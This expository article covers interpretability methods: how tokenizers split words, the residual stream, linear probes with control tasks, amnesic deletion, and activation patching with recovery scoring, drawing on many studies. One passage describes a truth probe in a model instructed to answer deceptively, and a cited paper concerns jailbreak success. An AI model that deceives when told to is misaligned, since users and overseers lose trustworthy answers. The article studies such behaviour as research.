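# Activation patching at a subword as a test of whether a probed representation is used

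## Subwords, the residual stream and linear probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network computes a vector for each piece of the text at each stage of processing, and much of what interpretability researchers study is what these vectors contain. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property of a word, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from its vector. A successful probe shows that the vector contains this information, but not whether the model uses it to predict the next word. Researchers usually test that with activation patching.

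### How a tokenizer cuts a word

A language model works on subwords, or tokens, rather than on letters or words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these subwords, each of which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives the list of entry numbers. Pythia-70M, a small open model built for research, has a vocabulary of 50,304 entries. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example "The man I saw yesterday", which becomes five subwords numbered 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066. The space before a word counts as part of the subword, so "man" at the start of a line and "man" mid-sentence are different entries.

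In byte-pair encoding, the method behind the tokenizers of Pythia and OpenAI's older GPT-2, developers build the vocabulary by starting from single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new entry, until the vocabulary is full. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. A common word ends up as one piece, while a rare one stays in several. In GPT-2, according to Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, "apple" is a single subword, while "dramatisation" is three ("dram", "at", "isation"), as is "alpaca" ("al", "p", "aca").

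Grammar plays no part in this, so the cuts often don't match a word's grammatical parts. The first cut in "dramatisation" falls inside "drama". Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that in Pythia's vocabulary "uphold" is one subword but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds", so the ending that marks the verb as singular has no subword of its own. Capital letters matter too, since "say" is one subword while "SAY" is split into "SA" and "Y". A researcher studying how a model represents a word may therefore have one vector to look at or several, depending more on the word's spelling and frequency than on anything linguistic.

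### The residual stream

Each entry number selects a row of a table, the embedding matrix, and this row is the first vector at that position. In Pythia-70M it has 512 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (six of them in Pythia-70M), each with two parts: an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. Writing hᵢ(ℓ) for the vector at position i after layer ℓ, the rule is

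hᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

where aᵢ(ℓ) is the output of the attention block and mᵢ(ℓ) the output of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Unrolled, the rule makes the vector at any layer equal to the original embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added at that position. A contribution stays in the sum unless some later layer cancels it.

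A state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, and its site is that layer and position. Pythia-70M has six layers plus the embeddings, so the five subwords of "The man I saw yesterday" give 35 sites. Experiments that test whether the model uses a representation target one of these sites.

The MLP's input differs between models. In most, it is the sum after attention has added its output; in Pythia, attention and the MLP start from the same state and run in parallel. The update rule holds in both cases, but it does not hold exactly for every current model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design with several parallel copies of the residual stream, in which each layer also mixes the copies with a learned matrix before adding its output. A "state" in such a model is a small stack of vectors, and an experimenter has to decide whether to replace all of them.

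Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. A layer has several attention heads that work side by side. At every position a head multiplies the state (after rescaling it) by three learned matrices and so obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of qᵢ with kⱼ gives a score for how much position i should draw on position j. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output of the head is then the weighted sum of the values,

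Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

multiplied by one more learned matrix; the outputs of the heads together make up aᵢ. The MLP has a more local job. It takes the state at a single position, expands it with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number and contracts the result back to the original length. It can compute something new from what is already at the position, but it has no access to any other.

A model needs both its attention and MLP blocks to combine the subwords of a split word, a process called detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words such as "table" into two subwords, "ta" and "ble", and gave them to Llama 2-7B. They found that attention carries a signal from the first subword to the last, where the MLP combines it with the last subword's own vector.

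After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state at the last position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next subword. Because the model uses only the last position for this prediction, the information that "man" is singular must reach "park" if the model is to continue "The man in the park" with "is" and not "are". Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a plausible route for sentences of this type. In their account, the embedding of "man" already contains something that stands for "singular noun". In a later layer, the query at the last position matches the key at "man", which gives "man" a large attention weight, and the head copies the number information to the last position. The final state then has a larger dot product with the unembedding vectors of "is", "has"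 and "does" than with those of "are", "have" and "do".

### The causal mask

The sum over j in the attention formula runs only up to position i. During training, a model predicts every next subword of a text at once, and it would learn nothing useful if it could copy each answer from the next position. The designers therefore use a causal mask, which sets the weight αᵢⱼ to zero whenever j is greater than i.

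At every layer, a state therefore depends only on the subwords at or before its own position. This is true at the embedding layer because each vector comes from the subword at its position. If it is true after one layer, it is also true after the next, because attention at position i uses only states at positions up to i, and the MLP uses only the state at position i.

When Pythia processes "upholds" as "up" and "holds", the states at "up" are the same at every layer however the sentence continues, so they cannot represent the whole word. Only the state at the last subword can draw on all the subwords in the word. Even that state, as Nanda notes, is computed without access to the next subword, which might still belong to the same word.

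For the same reason, a property can be read only at some positions. Suppose the tokenizer splits the plural noun in "The alpacas in the park" into "al", "p", "acas", and compare this text with "The alpaca in the park". The two texts are identical up to and including "p", so their states are too, and no probe could read the noun's number at those positions. The number becomes readable at the third subword at the earliest, and attention can then spread it to any later position. Context helps only if it comes before the noun. In "one deer", the state at "deer" can reflect that the noun is singular, but in "the deer is" it cannot, because "is" comes after "deer".

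All of this applies to models that generate text from left to right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) observes that much of the older probing literature studied BERT and its relatives. Attention in those models runs in both directions, so findings about which subword of a word holds which information do not apply to left-to-right models.

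### Linear probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes a single number from a state h:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of weights with the same length as h, and b is a constant. A probe for grammatical number, for example, predicts "plural" if the score is above zero and "singular" otherwise. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. For Pythia-70M, such a probe has only 513 adjustable numbers. Geometrically, the score depends on how far the state extends in the direction of w, and components at right angles to w have no effect.

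To train one, a researcher collects sentences in which the nouns have known labels, runs the model on each and stores the state at a chosen site, for example the third layer at the last subword of the noun. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The language model's own weights do not change. Because the probe can only take a weighted sum, success means that the information was already in the state in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

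Properties with more than two values need one weight vector per value and a softmax over the scores. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained such probes on Pythia-410M to assign each word one of 16 parts of speech. The held-out accuracy, which is the share of words the probe labelled correctly in sentences not used to fit it, was 0.82 (the median over 19 stages of the model's training). Fitting the probes on a sixty-fourth of the data lowered it to 0.72, so the figure depends on how much data the probe had as well as on what is in the states.

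Held-out sentences can still contain words the probe saw in training. "Men" is plural in every sentence, so a probe that has only memorized a list of plural nouns will do well on any test set that repeats them. To measure how well a probe can do by memorizing words, Wang and colleagues also trained each probe on a control task, adapted from Hewitt and Liang, in which every word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same throughout. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's label. For two of the twelve properties, a word's distance from the word it grammatically depends on and its depth in the parse of the sentence, the probes did better on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones at every stage of training. Word identity is evidently very easy to read from the residual stream, so a probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well it could do from word identity alone.

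The other remedy is to use different words for training and testing the probe. Nanda did this in an afternoon's experiment on GPT-2 Small. He fed the model a fixed opening followed by seven random English words of one to three subwords each, and trained a probe on the state at the last subword of each word to predict the word's place among the seven. The training prompts used 80% of his dictionary and the test prompts used the remaining 20%. The probe clearly worked for the early words but did much less well on the later ones. It could tell a second word from a third even when both ended at the same position in the prompt.

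Splitting the dictionary did not rule out every shortcut. If a word's last subword begins with a space, that subword is the whole word. At any given position in the prompt, a one-subword word is more likely to be a later word in the count, so the probe may have relied on the space. Nanda lists this among the experiment's weaknesses, and a similar problem can arise whenever words differ in how many subwords they have.

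Nanda's probe took its input from one subword per word. Other probes combine the states of several subwords. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, for example, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) summed the states of all the subwords in the input before fitting their probes for number, gender and tense.

### Does the next word depend on what the probe reads?

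Suppose a probe for grammatical number has high held-out accuracy. It returns "plural" from the state at "men" in "The men in the park", and from the states at the three subwords of "alpacas" in "The alpacas in the park". In both cases, the model then assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". These results do not by themselves show that the model predicts "are" because of the representation the probe found.

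That may be right. But attention may instead carry number to the end of the sentence from another component of the state, with the component the probe reads having no effect on the verb. The probe would be equally accurate in either case. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the components that mark a plural noun change the verb when altered.

Activation patching copies the state at the noun from a run on "The men in the park" into a run on "The man in the park", then continues the computation. If this makes "are" more likely relative to "is", the choice of verb depends on something in that state.

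## Why a readable representation may not be used

To conclude that the model picks "are" because of what a probe reads at "men", one needs four claims beyond the probe's accuracy:

1. The probe found number in the state, and did not simply memorize which words are plural.
2. What it found is number, and not something that tends to accompany number in the probe's training sentences.
3. Some later part of the model reads the state at this layer and position.
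4. That part reads the same component of the state as the probe, and not another copy of the information.

High accuracy on held-out sentences guarantees none of them.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The usual check for memorizing is the control task, which gives each word a fixed random label. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition wherever it occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

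Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an older language model without a transformer's attention blocks. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were nearly equal in accuracy on the real tags, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorizing words. The choice of measure also changed which layer looked better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

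*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control label never changes, so memorizing each word's label is the best strategy for the control but not for real tagging. Researchers still use random-label controls, but adapt the labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state from a written-out chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives each position its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 probes beat this second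 control.

A control with shuffled labels sometimes overturns a probing result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes on six models to read the typical colour of an object. The right answer was among a probe's ten best guesses 82 to 88% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88 to 99%, because there are few colour words and a probe can list the common ones whatever the model's state contains.

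*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But both accuracies used to calculate selectivity come from probes and can be computed without running the model's remaining layers, so we cannot tell from selectivity whether those layers use the property.

### Reading something that only accompanies the cause

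Suppose every plural noun in the probe's sentences follows "many" or "three". Attention may have copied information about that word to the noun's position, and the probe may read this information while the model determines number from the noun itself. Testing the probe on held-out sentences with the same pattern would not reveal this mismatch.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this kind of mismatch in a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". The researchers broke its states down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each state as a sum of a few of 16,384 learned directions, called features. They then ranked the features twice, first by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights and then by how strongly the model's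 choice of answer responded to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

Subtracting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and subtracting 54 changed it for 27%. Subtracting an equal number of features that only the probe relied on changed the answer for 6%, and subtracting random features changed it for 1%. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did.

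The contrast is real but smaller than those figures suggest. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The shared features also had an advantage because they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. Much of what this probe reads seems to affect the model's answers less than it affects the probe's output, but it still has some effect on the answers.

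If probes tended to find what models use, one might expect models with more readable syntax to have better grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which word in a sentence depends on which, and scored each probe by the share of these links it got right. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a good sentence and a bad one that differ in a single grammatical point. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is paired with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model passes a pair if it gives the good sentence the higher probability.

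Across the 32 models, none of the probes' scores significantly predicted the BLiMP score (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" gave a significant fit, and only for two of the probes. That fit is doubtful, because a control probe trained on similarity of word meaning, not syntax, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms. The probes were also poor predictors of results on individual sentence pairs. In three of four difficult sets, whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, matched whether the model passed the pair only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly better probe scores on the pairs they passed.

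Agarwal and colleagues write that this negative finding "preempts" the question of whether models use the probed representations. That seems too strong, because all 32 models could use them and still differ in grammatical performance for other reasons. Most BLiMP scores were also well above 0.7, which leaves little variation to explain. The study does show that probe accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour directly.

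### Copies that nothing reads

In one case, the model's architecture alone shows that a readable representation is not used. Attention in each layer reads the states output by the previous layer. No attention follows the last layer, and the model predicts the next subword from the last position alone. In "The men in the park", the state at "men" after Pythia-70M's sixth and last layer therefore cannot affect the verb, however accurately a probe reads grammatical number from it.

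*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports the same thing over a wider range of layers in a vision transformer. Such a model divides an image into square patches and keeps a residual stream for each, plus one for an extra position, called CLS, from which it computes its answer. The model they studied had 12 layers and counted one to ten black shapes on a grid with perfect accuracy. In the final layers, linear probes could decode the total count from the states at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those states with states from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer.

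At the CLS position, by contrast, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers on, but patching changed the answer only in the last few layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding count information to CLS after the middle layers, which would weaken the effect of patching it early. So a position can be on the path to the output and still have little influence on it at a given layer.

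### Deleting what the probe found

An older way to test for use is to delete the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with iterative nullspace projection. They fitted a linear probe to the states and removed the probe's directions from every state. For a single direction ŵ of length one, this means replacing h with

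h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

They then fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, with the input words left visible. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

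| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
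| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read where phrases start and end, but BERT did just as well without that information at this layer. As Elazar and colleagues point out, it may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The row for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states destroys nearly everything, and removing dimensions at random was almost as harmful.

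Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. Gentler methods gave better results. Mean projection, for example, removes one direction per label, running from the average state of all other words to the average state of words with that label. Removing grammatical relations this way took out 41 directions and lowered BERT's accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, though much less than the original accuracy of 7% suggested.

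Many later studies delete only the direction that their probe found, which can miss a second copy of the same information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a state stores the same binary value y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number without loss. If the model also reads y from the second number, its behaviour will not change, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the model does not use y.

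Jiang found this pattern in small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string of binary digits so far contains an odd number of ones. Deleting the probe's direction reduced their accuracy by at most 4.9%. The models did need the information, because it was the answer they had to give. Probes refitted after the deletion were as accurate as before. When Jiang deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had, the models lost 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 3.9% when the deleted directions were random.

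Even a complete deletion is a different test from a patch. Deletion can leave the model with a state that no text would produce, and the resulting loss of accuracy could also come from general damage. A patch inserts a state that the model computed for another input, and the experimenter predicts which answer the model will switch to. General damage could make the model worse at choosing a verb, but it would not consistently favour "are" after a patch from "men" and "is" after a patch from "man".

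A patch also replaces every copy of the information within the state, including those that no probe has found. In a pretrained Mamba model, which processes text with a running memory instead of attention, Jiang found no layer where deleting the probe's direction for the odd-or-even task had a clear effect, but patching the whole state at one late layer closed 97.5% of the gap between the two runs' scores. Because a patch copies everything else in the state too, some experimenters replace only the component along the probe's direction.

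### A case where the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain what a model should track in ordinary text. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. It does not strictly need the depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point, or the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

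The models had two layers with one attention head each. The basic task used 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and four harder versions went up to 40 types and a depth of 18. Accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their openers was 98% or higher throughout.

Linear probes on the final layer of the basic model predicted depth and distance, but their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and only 0.35 for distance, so distance was only faintly readable. Depth was more readable in the harder versions, where the probe explained 71 to 89% of its variance, yet deleting the depth direction there did not lower accuracy. Deleting the two main directions of the distance probe did not lower accuracy either, while deleting two random directions lowered it by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the distance probe's eight main directions lowered accuracy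 by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions.

Intervening on attention gave a different result. At each closing bracket, the head in the second layer put about 98% of its weight on the matching opener. When Sharma and colleagues masked this one connection, setting its weight to zero as the causal mask does for later positions, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967. Masking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

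The geometry that the probes found apparently helps the head to find the matching opener, so the model may not rely on the connection alone. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the head's queries and keys, the weight on that opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many directions they removed.

Timing may explain the conflict. The probes read the output of the last layer, and a deletion at that point comes after attention has found the opener. Jiang's objection applies too, since another copy of the distance information could have survived the removal of two or even eight directions. Part of the fall in attention may be general damage, because removing random directions from the residual stream also harmed these models. The experiments show that the model depends on the connection to the opener, but they do not rule out that it also uses depth or distance.

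Sharma and colleagues also ran a patching test, in which they changed the type of one opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then copied in the state at the closing position from the run on the original string. Patching before the second layer's attention repaired none of the error, and patching after it repaired all of it. They note that the complete repair was inevitable, because after the last attention block each position computes its output alone. The lack of repair before that block is the informative result, since it indicates that the opening bracket's type had not yet reached the closing position.

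A model trained from a different random start used attention in the first layer instead. The researchers also trained the same architecture on simple sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject despite other nouns in between. Masking the connection from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models, and the fourth used both layers. A single connection is most likely to matter this much in two-layer models whose task is essentially to find one earlier item, so the result may not hold for larger models.

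### States that matter although probes read them poorly

Patching can also change the answer where probes perform poorly. In the vision transformer, Huang and Chang compared an image of two shapes with one in which they had erased the second shape. They copied the state at the remaining shape's position from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, even though the same shape is at that position in both images. The reverse patch changed the answer from two to one. Yet probes at these positions and layers were poor at reading the total.

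However, the patching test was easier to pass, because it only required the model's answer to change from one to two, while the probe had to distinguish ten counts. With more shapes, patching often moved the answer toward the source's count without reaching it. Copying the state at one shape in a four-shape image into a one-shape run produced the answer two, never four. These states probably hold a rough indication of the count that is enough to change the model's answer but too imprecise for the probe.

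Nadaf's main experiment concerned function vectors. To make one, he ran a model on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and on prompts without examples, then averaged the difference between the states at the last position. Adding this vector to the state in a new prompt often makes the model perform the task with no examples. He then used the logit lens to check whether the answer was readable in the states of ordinary prompts, without the vector added. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to a state from an earlier layer. He counted the answer as readable if it made the top ten for more than 10% of prompts.

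Across 12 tasks and six models, there were 10 cases out of 72 in which adding the vector worked but the logit lens could not read the answer, and three in which the logit lens could read the answer but adding the vector did not work. The clearest example of the first kind was the capitals task in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% correct answers, while the logit lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five involved object colours, where probes trained on shuffled labels scored so well that a real probe could hardly score higher.

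The vector's content may still be readable despite these results, because the logit lens tests for the answer and not for the task. The vector may encode the task of naming the capital, which the later layers then perform. A probe trained to identify the model's task might easily detect this.

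## What copying one state from a source run into a target run does

Copying the state at "men" into the run on "The man in the park" takes three passes through the model. The source run processes the sentence that supplies the state, and the target run processes the sentence that will receive it. The patched run repeats the target run with the copied state in place. With Pythia-70M, an experimenter would proceed as follows:

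1. Run the model on the source input, "The men in the park", and store the state at every layer and position.
2. Run the model on the target input, "The man in the park", and record its scores for "are" and "is".
3. Start the target input again and pause after a chosen layer, say the second. Overwrite the state at "man" with the state that the source run had at the same layer and position.
4. Let the remaining layers run without further changes.
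5. Score the output by how far it has moved from the target run's output toward the source run's.

Researchers usually repeat the last three steps for every layer and for several positions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise patching large pieces, such as whole states, before smaller ones, such as single attention heads.

To write the patch as a formula, let sⱼ(k), tⱼ(k) and pⱼ(k) be the states at position j after layer k in the source, target and patched runs. A patch at layer ℓ and position i sets

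pᵢ(ℓ) = sᵢ(ℓ)

pⱼ(ℓ) = tⱼ(ℓ) for every other position j

Above layer ℓ, the model applies its ordinary update rule to the patched run's states. The source and target positions don't have to match. For example, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies states from many points in a written-out chain of reasoning to the last position of a prompt for a direct answer.

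Papers use different names for the two inputs. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "source" and "target". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy from a "clean" prompt into a "corrupted" one, and Heimersheim and Nanda copy from a "source" into a "destination". *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) calls the receiving prompt the "base". *Test, then Route* (2026) copies from a "donor" into a "base", *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) from a "donor" into a "target", and *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) from a "reference" into a "target". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) has a "base" and a "contrast" prompt. "Clean" and "corrupted" cause the most confusion because researchers patch in both directions, so the clean prompt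 can be the source in one experiment and the target in the next. Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

### What a patch can reach

The patch at "man" after the second of Pythia-70M's six layers cannot affect the lower layers, which have already run, or the states at "The", because the causal mask blocks attention to later positions. In layer 3, the attention and MLP blocks at "man" compute with the new state, and the attention heads at "in", "the" and "park" can also use it. The change can then spread through the higher layers. Counting the patched state, the patch can alter 17 of the sentence's 35 states: five at "man" and four at each of the three later positions.

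At "park", however, layer 3 still starts from the target run's own state. If a head in layer 1 or 2 has already copied "singular" from "man" to "park", that information stays in the sum. Later layers may also read it at "in" or "the". The patched run then has a plural noun but singular information about it at later words. A patch at a word usually has less effect in deeper layers because the model may already have copied more of the old information elsewhere, and fewer layers remain to read the new state. At the position where the model predicts the next word, the effect usually grows with depth, as more of the information arrives there.

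Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found that the positions that matter for patching change unusually sharply between layers 16 and 17. Yan gave Llama-3-8B additions with numbers up to 999 and counted a patch as a success only if the model gave the source run's sum. Up to layer 16, replacing the states at all positions except the last succeeded about 99% of the time, while replacing only the last state never did. From layer 17 on, replacing the last state always succeeded, and replacing all the others almost never did. Switching off attention in layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but starting one layer earlier reduced it to about zero. The last of the necessary information evidently reaches the final position in layer 17.

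Information can also take many layers to move from the changed word to the final position. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories that ended with a line like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". They changed one relation in the story, such as "brother" to "uncle", and tried to undo the change by patching. The effect of patching fell with depth at the changed word and rose at the final position. In versions of GPT-2 that they had trained fully on the task, the effect was low at both positions across a wide range of layers, because much of the information had moved to words in between. Patches at the word and at the final position can therefore both fail even though the model uses the word.

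Patching a late position at too early a layer fails for a different reason. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a model that chooses between named options, each with a marker in the prompt. The experiment swapped the names, then copied the original states back in at the markers. Copying them before layer 13 restored less than 5% of the original preference, because the marker states still picked up information from the swapped names in layers 13 to 16. Copying them at layer 16 restored more than half.

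What a patch transfers can also depend on the layer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a given shape. Source and target differed in both the image and the question, and the patch was at the colon where the model had to answer. Patches up to layer 20 left the target's answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. In layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter from the target's image that was in the panel correct for the source, so the state must have held a location. From layer 30, it gave the source's letter at least 95% of the time.

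### Patches with predictable results

After the last of Qwen3-VL's 36 layers, a patch at the colon had to produce the source's letter, because the model computes its prediction from that state alone. In any model that generates text from left to right, the results of several patches follow from the architecture:

| Patch | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding of the only subword that differs | The source run's output | It has the same effect as typing the source's subword |
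| Any layer, at a position before the first difference | No change | The two runs have identical states there |
| Any layer, at all positions together | The source run's output | The layers above receive only the source's states |
| Last layer, at the predicting position | The source run's output | The unembedding reads only this state |
| Last layer, at an earlier position | No change in the prediction | No attention follows to carry the state onward |

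If the source and target texts differ in several subwords, patching the embedding of just one of them is the same as running the model on the target text with that subword replaced by the one from the source.

These results determine both ends of the usual graph of effect by layer. For "man" and "men", a patch at the noun must have its full effect at the embedding and none after the last layer. A patch at "park" must have no effect at the embedding, because both sentences have the same subword there, and its full effect after the last layer. An experiment can therefore only discover the effects at the layers in between. Patching every position together reveals nothing at any layer, so *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches only the last position before the model makes its choice.

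Some predictable results are harder to recognize. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models example sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They made a second prompt with the labels swapped. Then they copied the attention keys and values at the label positions, in every layer, from the second prompt into the first. In all three models, this had exactly the same effect as swapping the labels.

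Gao and Gao point out that copying the keys and values at the labels in every layer had to reproduce the effect of the exchange. The prompts differ only at the labels, so the other positions start from the same embeddings. If those positions also read the same keys and values at the labels, their states agree after the first layer, and by the same argument after every later one. The result therefore "only checks the harness", the code that does the patching. Copying the keys and values in layers 21 to 29 alone was a real test. In SmolLM3-3B, it accounted for 2.94 of the 5.55 nats (units of log-probability) by which the exchange had shifted the answer.

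Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, seems to have missed a case of this kind. Marín added either a right or a wrong one-subword answer to a question and patched states from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. Because the two texts differ only in their last subword, patching the state there must completely restore the source run's output at every layer, and patching any earlier position must have no effect.

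Marín found average effects near zero in LLaMA-2 13B and near or above full recovery in StableLM-2. He excluded StableLM-2 because he reasoned that no valid patch at the first layer could restore the answer, and he took the near-zero effects in LLaMA-2 as a sign that no single layer was decisive. But if the patch was at the added answer, as the design suggests, both models should have shown a recovery of exactly 1 on every question. In that case, the near-zero average in LLaMA-2 points to a fault in the procedure, and StableLM-2's average of 1.38 on some questions doesn't fit either. Neither result is evidence of where the models process the answer.

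Running a few patches with predictable results before the real experiment would expose such faults. A self-patch, which writes a run's own state back into it, serves the same purpose.

### Scoring the output

For a choice between two words, the usual score is the logit difference:

LD = logit("are") − logit("is")

The logit difference (LD) is positive when the model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, LD equals the natural logarithm of the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is". An LD of +3 means "are" is about 20 times as likely as "is".

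Recovery is the share of the gap between the target's score and the source's that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_source − LD_target)

Suppose the source run scores +3, the target run −2 and the patched run +1.5. The patch has moved the score 3.5 of the 5 points from target to source, so recovery is 3.5/5 = 0.70. Recovery is 0 if the patch doesn't change the score and 1 if it brings the score to the source's. It can also be below 0 or above 1.

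When the source and target scores are close together, the formula divides by a small number and the result can be very large. Curth and colleagues therefore used only stories in which changing the relation also changed the model's top answer. They also set negative recoveries to zero, so their results don't show when a patch pushes the answer in the wrong direction.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the patched target gives the source's answer. The example above counts as a flip because its score, +1.5, is positive. A patch with a recovery of 0.30 would leave the score at −0.5 and count as a failure, even though it clearly had an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using all-or-nothing scores when searching for relevant components, because most components contribute only a little. They consider such scores more suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

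Logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model. If the damage makes "are" and "is" equally likely, the score rises from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.40, even though the patch supplied no information about number. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately to see whether the right answer's logit has risen or only the wrong one's has fallen. *Test, then Route* protects its flip rate against damage by counting a flip only if the two permitted answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

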